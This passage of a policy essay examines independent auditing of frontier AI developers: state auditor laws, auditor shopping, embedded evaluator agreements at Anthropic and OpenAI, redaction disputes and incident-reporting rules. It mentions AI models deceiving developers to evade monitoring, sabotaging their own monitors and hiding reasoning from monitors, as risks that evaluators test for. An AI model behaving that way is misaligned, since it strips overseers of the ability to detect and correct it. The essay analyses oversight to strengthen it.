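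SB 813 regulates auditors but does not require developers to use them. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the rules for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, can manage conflicts of interest and are free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The agency must also hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including the engineers should bring in knowledge of how the systems work, and it also gives the companies a voice in how the state defines a competent auditor.

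A developer that wants an audit in California chooses its own auditor, and SB 813 doesn't require anyone to send the audit to the state. Instead, each IVO sends the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarizes its methods and describes changes to its governance and funding. The agency must have procedures for suspending an IVO, and must consider material misrepresentation in audit reports as one of the grounds. Since the agency won't routinely receive the audits, it will probably have to rely on complaints or accidents to learn of a misrepresentation.

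The 2025 text of AB 1405, a California bill introduced that year, would require AI auditors to enroll in a public register before conducting certain audits. Anyone could report an enrolled auditor's misconduct to the agency that runs the register. The auditor would give its audit report to the company it had audited. Registration is a weaker filter than designation because it identifies auditors without certifying their skill.

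Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which also covers incident reporting. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers will presumably pick their own auditors. Like the yearly check of Anthropic's procedures, a compliance audit could find that a company followed every rule even though its model is dangerous.

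| Measure | Status | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who picks the auditor? | Who receives the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, every year from 2026 | The developer | The public, in redacted form; the attorney general, in full on request |
| SB 813, California | Signed in September 2026 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | The client; no duty to send it to the state |
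| AB 1405, California | Introduced in 2025 | No | The client | The client |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | The developer | The developer; the public gets a summary |

California's deadline for its rules is the same day the Illinois duty begins, so a developer covered by the Illinois law might look for a California IVO before the state has designated any.

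Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obtain independent evaluations if they can find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

All of these measures let the company choose its auditor, which supporters of licensed private verifiers consider a strength. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a law professor now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short. In theory, a licensed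 private body could combine a company's expertise with an outsider's independence.

Fathom, the nonprofit that promoted the term "independent verification organization" (IVO), has a similar proposal. Developers could choose to be certified by an IVO in return for partial protection from certain lawsuits. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Verifiers would establish how dangerous a system is, and elected officials would decide what to do about it. SB 813 as enacted keeps the state-approved verifier but sets no required safety outcomes.

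Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI, objects in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a company free to choose its auditor will choose a lenient one. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid an agency to rate each package. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, just as it would certify IVOs.

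That certification did not stop customers from shopping for favorable ratings. A strict agency lost customers at once, while the penalty for an inaccurate rating came years later and was never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

Scholl also doubts Brundage and colleagues' expectation that customers will insist on strict audits. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire code because a fire could hurt the buyer. But much of the harm from an AI system might fall on people who never bought it, so some buyers could see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer cares about features.

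If failed audits stay private, a developer can keep hiring auditors until one passes its system. Suppose, for illustration, that each auditor independently has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system. The chance that five auditors in a row fail it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so a developer willing to try five has about a 67% chance of getting a pass it can publish.

A pass is then weaker evidence that a system is safe. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and an auditor passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If every developer gets one audit, 82% of the systems that pass are safe. If every developer can try up to five times, nearly all the safe systems pass, but so do two-thirds of the unsafe ones, and only 60% of the systems that pass are safe, even though the auditors are as strict as before. Five level 1 audits would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million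 on the estimates above, which a large developer could easily afford.

Real auditors wouldn't be fully independent of one another. If they all used the same tests, they would make the same mistakes, and a developer would gain little by trying a second auditor. Developers who knew which auditor was lenient would go straight there and need only one try. Making auditors register every engagement before it starts would help against developers who try several auditors, since four unexplained audits before a pass would look suspicious, but it would do little about an auditor that everyone knows to be lenient. Leading medical journals demand something similar of drug trials, so that companies can't publish only the ones that went well.

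Supporters of licensing can reply that the licence is supposed to deter lenient auditors. A verifier that could lose its whole business for passing dangerous systems would be foolish to risk it for one client. This works only if the government discovers lenient audits fairly soon and is willing to act. Catastrophic failures are rare, so a verifier might pass dangerous systems for years before a failure exposed it. Scholl adds that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would be left. A state with three competent AI auditors might hesitate for the same reason. The reply works better for Hadfield and Clark's design, in which the government monitors outcomes, than for SB 813, which doesn't send the audits to the agency that designates the auditors.

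Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from shopping for them. Scholl notes that reformers discussed this for the rating agencies, but he thinks it would also destroy the competition that is meant to make verifiers innovate. That seems too pessimistic, because auditors could still compete on accuracy if whoever assigned the work paid more for findings that held up when someone else repeated the test. Four economists have tried a similar scheme with auditors of polluting factories.

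### Random assignment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent technical staff repeated a sample of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated measurements.

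Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figure was often above it. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The result is directly relevant to Scholl's objection, because similar auditors reported truthfully far more often once their income stopped depending on the plant's goodwill. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the result can't show which change had the most effect. This matters for AI, where some of these changes would be much easier to copy than others.

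Random assignment requires enough competent auditors to choose from, and AI has few. Freedman told NPR that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organizations dedicated to safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Most private evaluators also specialize. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Apollo Research, which has 15 to 20 staff, works mainly on deception. If only three organizations can test a model's biological capabilities and one has close ties to the developer, random assignment will pick that one a third of the time.

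Central payment from a common fund would make even a single competent evaluator freer to report bad results. Re-checks need at least one more capable team, possibly a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. They would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for the second team to test, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

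It is less clear what the second team should measure. The Gujarat auditors had well-understood instruments and a legal limit for each pollutant. Deception has no agreed instrument or legal limit, so two honest evaluators could disagree without either being lenient. The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could penalize or close a plant, which is probably why more accurate reporting led to less pollution. A truthful AI audit that goes only to the client may change much less.

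Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the company they audit, including payment from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one yet because there is little evidence about which works best. Insurers are attractive because an insurer that passes a dangerous system may have to pay for the damage. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an old precedent for this. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, whose inspectors now check cars and medical devices.

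### Paid and unpaid evaluators in 2026

Anthropic has so far chosen to pay directly for its largest outside evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models from inside the company. Faculty's work will include testing safeguards and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow Anthropic's decisions and talk to its employees.

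Such access could come closer to level 3 than anything METR had in its pilot. But level 3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, and Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

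Accenture has a second tie to Anthropic. NPR reports that it works with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Even if Faculty's fee never depends on its findings, a damning report about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud when they appeared. Faculty has a similar incentive, though nobody has shown that it would do the same.

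On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that no payment should depend on its findings, and that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business with" those companies. No AI company owns Accenture, and there is no report that its payment depends on its findings. Whether it meets the condition on other business is harder to judge, because that depends on what "significant" means.

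As a rule of thumb in financial auditing, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, the payments would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, well below either threshold. But the managers of Faculty might see Anthropic as one of their most important clients, and a percentage of its parent company's revenue wouldn't show that. SB 813 has no percentage test and instead requires the agency to consider whether an applicant ensures that financial relationships don't affect its judgment, so the state would have to decide a case like this one itself.

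METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. When Anthropic hired Accenture, METR was in talks to take part in embedded evaluation using its own funding, and it has since received employee-like access. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves some subtler ones. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research center with staff from AI companies, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company employees. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

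Some of these ties would be hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but someone who left the company recently could still help as a subcontractor with a narrow task.

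An unpaid evaluator can still be reluctant to offend. METR writes that its need for good relationships affected smaller judgments during the pilot, and that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR has also openly disagreed with a company. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR (2026) wrote in its original review of that argument that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and later published an updated review alongside the original.

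## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish

Outsiders could weigh METR's disagreement with Anthropic only because METR was able to publish it. Some evaluators need the company's permission to publish. Even an evaluator that doesn't need permission can lose much of a finding between the first conversation about the work and the finished report.

### From the first agreement to the published report

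Suppose the laboratory that beat Larch's safeguards in 6 out of 40 attempts now has a right to publish. It agrees on a scope with Larch before it starts, and Larch can narrow the work by offering only the model it is about to release, not the stronger one its own staff use. Readers may never notice, because reports seldom discuss models that the evaluators didn't see.

The laboratory then needs evidence, and Larch can narrow the finding further by withholding logs, rejecting some of the laboratory's staff, or choosing which of its own employees the laboratory may interview. If Larch hands over the logs in the final week, the laboratory won't have time to read them all.

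Next, Larch reads the draft and asks for corrections. Some will improve the report. If two of the six successful attacks used a setting that no customer can switch on, readers should know that. But Larch might also ask the laboratory to replace "6 out of 40" with "a small number of attempts", which is true but much less informative. An opinion article in Financial Express sensibly argues that a company may challenge errors and supply more evidence, but that a dispute over wording shouldn't obscure a finding.

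Larch can also ask for redactions. It has a good case for cutting the exact prompts that got past its filter, but not the success rate. It may also want time to fix the weakness before the report comes out, which is reasonable if attackers could use the report. But if the fix takes three months and Larch replaces the model after two, the report will describe a model that nobody uses any more.

Finally, if the contract requires Larch's approval, Larch can stop the report altogether. It doesn't need to refuse, since it can just not answer.

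OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract clauses that required evaluators to submit publications for "review and approval in writing". Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the results an evaluator obtained from them, and the terms of the contract, so an evaluator who found the terms too strict couldn't disclose them. In one of the excerpts, most confidentiality obligations expired after two years, but trade secrets stayed protected for as long as they remained secret.

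OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research both published reports after such a review. The clauses don't show that OpenAI suppressed anything. But outsiders could not have known if it had, because an evaluator whose report OpenAI blocked could not have said so.

### The September pledges and the October negotiations

In September 2026 both companies promised better terms for outside evaluators. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to have access close to an employee's and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic and offer "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said that evaluators, which it calls assessors, should have "editorial independence".

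OpenAI then published its principles for this work on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles would give companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. An evaluator can keep its editorial independence under these terms if the company can cut only a few kinds of detail, but a company that can cut anything it considers confidential could remove the evidence for every conclusion in the report, even if the evaluator controls the conclusions themselves.

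In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

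Both measures would have drawbacks. Employees may not speak freely in front of a colleague whose job is to watch the interview. Brundage and colleagues also want to keep developers away from the tests. A ban on working at two companies would strain a small field, although an organization like METR could perhaps send different people to each.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

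OpenAI's distinction matters only if "confidential" is defined narrowly. Reuters saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract defined "confidential" as broadly as OpenAI's 2025 clauses did, the term would cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learned. The company could then block most of a report even without a right to approve the text.

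### Anthropic's three tiers

By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, at least with some evaluators, according to one person familiar with the talks. A week later it announced three tiers of access, which a second Reuters report describes. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

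METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text.

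SecureBio, the biology evaluator, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

The evaluators who see the least face the tightest control over publication, which would be odd if the only aim were to protect secrets. Anthropic's reason is that new evaluators are still learning how its models operate. That is a good reason for Anthropic to comment on a draft but a weaker reason for it to have a veto, because it could correct a mistaken report by publishing a reply. The first tier also works as a probation. SecureBio knows that Anthropic will read its review before deciding whether to promote it, so SecureBio has a reason to be gentle even if Anthropic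 never asks for changes.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough for evidence to refute, which makes it hard to distort the findings. But an assessment built around chosen claims can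 miss a danger that none of them mentions.

Apollo will see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavorable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI must authorize them.

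Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction, which thezvi quotes. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer chatting over lunch may be guessing, while outsiders can hold a company to its formal statement. But interviews are most valuable for what the files don't contain. Suppose an engineer at Larch says that her manager told the team to skip a test so that a model could go out on time. The evaluator could confirm from the logs that nobody ran the test, but probably not why. Larch would have to attest to its own misconduct, and asking it to do so might reveal who had talked. If Larch declined, readers would learn that a statement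 was missing, but not what it was about.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that OpenAI's 2025 clauses would have kept confidential. Transluce will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and the company's safety cases. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

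Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because METR's earlier assessment covered agents that four companies were already using internally. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users far more than the released ones did, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. The committee will receive the complete findings and also hears disputes about access and redactions. Much as under the Accord, an outside body does the checking, but only the company's own overseers receive the most sensitive results.

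METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

Goodfire's work is the least independent of the four. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. An outside specialist who mainly helps a company debug its models may well make them safer, but that role is closer to self-regulation than to independent verification.

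The table compares these agreements with OpenAI's 2025 clauses. A dash marks a term that these accounts don't give.

| Agreement | Access | Exclusions | Company approval before publication | Permitted redactions | Right to contest a redaction in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 clauses | Usually models meant for release; more if the test needed it | — | Yes, in writing | Confidential information, defined broadly | None in the excerpts |
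| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | One narrow investigation | Matters outside its scope | Yes | Approval covers the whole report | — |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | — | No | Some, at Anthropic's request | Yes |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | No | Narrowly defined | Yes, without revealing the text |
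| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Code, data and model versions relevant to four claims | Employees OpenAI hasn't authorized; material withheld for feasibility, security or intellectual property | Only for employees' statements that Apollo can't establish itself | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavorable | Can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety cases | Anything further that OpenAI declines to provide | No, but it can't publish results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Can say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
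| OpenAI and METR | Samples from one large training run | Other training runs | — | Confidential information | — |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | — | — | Confidential information | — |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees tell an evaluator what it has missed. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

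Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has reasons to be critical of his former employer, but he also knows better than most outsiders what the evaluators asked for. thezvi writes that OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, remaining employees may now hesitate to speak to an assessor.

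Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI gives each assessor different terms and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies the claims. thezvi welcomes the assessments but says none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

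OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and aimed at the most important safety claims.

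Both sides may have a point about the access, but the critics are right that the protocols OpenAI announced in November don't provide the employee-like access Altman had promised. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer. OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord, and it is doing more than the Accord requires, since its assessors will publish reports.

A small team may be unable to audit an AI lab thoroughly even with full access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", referring to METR's team at Anthropic. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. He would rather have the six evaluators than none, but thinks people should treat their findings as those of a pilot. In the same article, John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills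 Information Security, welcomed the arrangement as rare and hoped it would become standard, but did not address the number of evaluators.

Krell is right if the aim is to vouch for a whole company. Apollo's six people have 24 person-months, or six person-months for each of their four claims. They can't read everything, and they're likely to miss rare problems in a small sample. If one transcript in 1,000 showed an agent sabotaging its own monitors, an evaluator who read 500 at random would have about a 39% chance of seeing one. But a small team can still show that a particular safeguard fails, as a single METR researcher did at Anthropic in a few weeks.

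### What companies have a right to keep secret

Some of what evaluators see should stay secret. A report that explained exactly how to get a nerve agent recipe past a model's filter would help people planning an attack more than it would help the public. Customers haven't agreed to let strangers read their conversations. Legal privilege protects what companies tell their lawyers, and without it companies might avoid asking for advice. Trade secrets deserve some protection too, because a company that expects its evaluators to leak its methods will show them less.

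These reasons don't all justify the same restriction. An evaluator can report how often customers misused a model without quoting any of them, and can report that a filter failed without including instructions that others could misuse. Legal privilege is harder to work around, because a company that asked its lawyers to run an accident inquiry might be able to withhold much of what they wrote from evaluators.

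The hardest conflicts concern the design and training of models. Much of what outsiders know about AI agents' intentions comes from the agents' written chains of thought. Suppose a company found a design that cost half as much to run but did most of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. The company would want to hide the design from its rivals, while an evaluator would want to warn people that monitors could no longer read what the model was planning.

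Training methods raise the same difficulty. Under OpenAI's principles, assessors should ask whether training rewards deception. To answer, they need to know what the company rewards, and many of those details are also worth money to a competitor.

OpenAI lets Apollo look at training data and rewards but can limit how much of that evidence Apollo publishes. Anthropic doesn't share model architecture with METR, so METR would have to infer a design change from its effects, such as shorter written reasoning on hard problems. For outsiders, restricting publication is usually better than restricting access, because an evaluator who knows a secret can take it into account. An evaluator who knew about the design change, for example, could write that a recent change had made the model harder to monitor, without saying what the change was. The company would still lose something, because rivals would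 learn that such a design works.

### Ways to keep redactions honest

The easiest remedy is for the evaluator to describe what the company cut. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. They were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of them affected METR's conclusions. A list like this puts almost no burden on the company, and it helps readers judge whether the cuts seem meant to protect trade secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

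Evaluators can review a report more thoroughly if they see its full text. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review has a section on Anthropic's case and the redactions in the public version.

A statement about redactions doesn't cover evidence left out of the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but that the company's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including a staff survey and internal tests. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out. A reader told only that there were no redactions to discuss might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had published everything relevant.

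Another remedy is to take the decision away from the company. The Financial Express article proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when disclosure could cause harm. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and any serious disagreement. Similarly, a judge may read a disputed document in private before deciding whether the other side may see it.

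A neutral reviewer would help most when a company calls an embarrassing fact a security risk. The reviewer would have to understand the technology without depending on the company for work, which rules out much of a small field. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute might qualify. But any reviewer would be one more party that could leak the secret. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already hears Transluce's disputes, but its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so they aren't neutral.

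METR made its own proposal on 14 October. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's November agreements largely meet the last request. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work, which no evaluator bound by the 2025 clauses could safely have done. OpenAI conceded much less on interviews, since it chooses whom Apollo may talk to and must attest to much of what Apollo learns from them.

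A company can still decline to invite the evaluator back. More than 200 researchers have signed the September open letter on embedded evaluators, which also asks for protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Transluce, for example, hopes for a longer assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details. A contract for several years, or a law that guaranteed access, would reduce this pressure more than a better redaction clause would.

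### What "nothing important was removed" tells a reader

Evaluators often assure readers that the company's cuts didn't matter, as METR and its partner Redwood Research did after investigating the Hugging Face attack. These assurances are real evidence, because the evaluator saw both versions and would lose the reputation it depends on if it were caught lying about the difference.

But the assurance covers only the step from the draft to the published text. Readers can't tell from it whether the evaluator saw everything it needed, or whether it left something out of the draft because it expected the company to object. The evaluator also decides what counts as "important", and usually means important to the conclusions. A reader who wanted to check the reasoning might have found the redacted evidence important.

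Suppose companies remove something important from 20 of every 100 reports. In half of those cases the evaluator recognizes this and won't give the assurance, and in the other half it persuades itself that the cut was minor. Ninety reports will then carry the assurance, and 10 of them, or about 11%, will have lost something important. The assurance has roughly halved a reader's reason to worry. (The numbers are invented.)

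This works only if evaluators are free to withhold the assurance. If a contract required them to always give it, all 100 reports would include it and readers would be back at 20%. If evaluators may leave it out but may not explain why, its absence becomes a warning. In the example, all ten reports without it had lost something important.

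## What companies must report to governments

An evaluator can examine a company's models only with the company's permission, but incident-reporting laws require the company to tell a public authority about certain events. California has had such a law since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. A similar duty has applied in the European Union since August 2025. But the three American laws cover so few events that officials could wait a long time for a report.

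### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, use the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
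- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

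Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help design a nerve agent, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. If an agent stole $900 million from a bank without injuring anyone, the loss would fall below the law's $1 billion threshold.

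Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it requires several conditions to be met together. The developer has to decide whether its model deceived it or just used every available means to finish a task, and whether the episode shows that a catastrophe has become more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can answer these questions without the kind of information that incident reports are supposed to provide. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold.

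The exception for tests is easier to defend. In tests, developers try to get their models to deceive them, and they would have a reason to try less hard if they had to report every success.

### Deadlines, and when the clock starts

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed the same deadline, and would have required a report only when an incident had definitely occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders got her to accept 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Illinois has also chosen 72 hours from reasonable belief.

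In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police, so the office that normally receives AI incident reports might not be the first to hear about the most urgent incidents.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose that on 1 March an engineer at Larch, the invented developer, finds logs suggesting that a model hid dangerous actions from the company's monitors. Larch investigates and confirms on 11 March that this was a critical safety incident. In California, Larch could plausibly treat the confirmation as its discovery and report on 26 March. In New York and Illinois, it would have to report by 4 March if the logs alone were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

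California may shorten its deadline. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would cut it from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them before returning on 7 December. If the deadline still ran from discovery, Larch would have until 13 March, nine days later than in New York, even though California's deadline would look stricter.

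The European duty covers more developers. It applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

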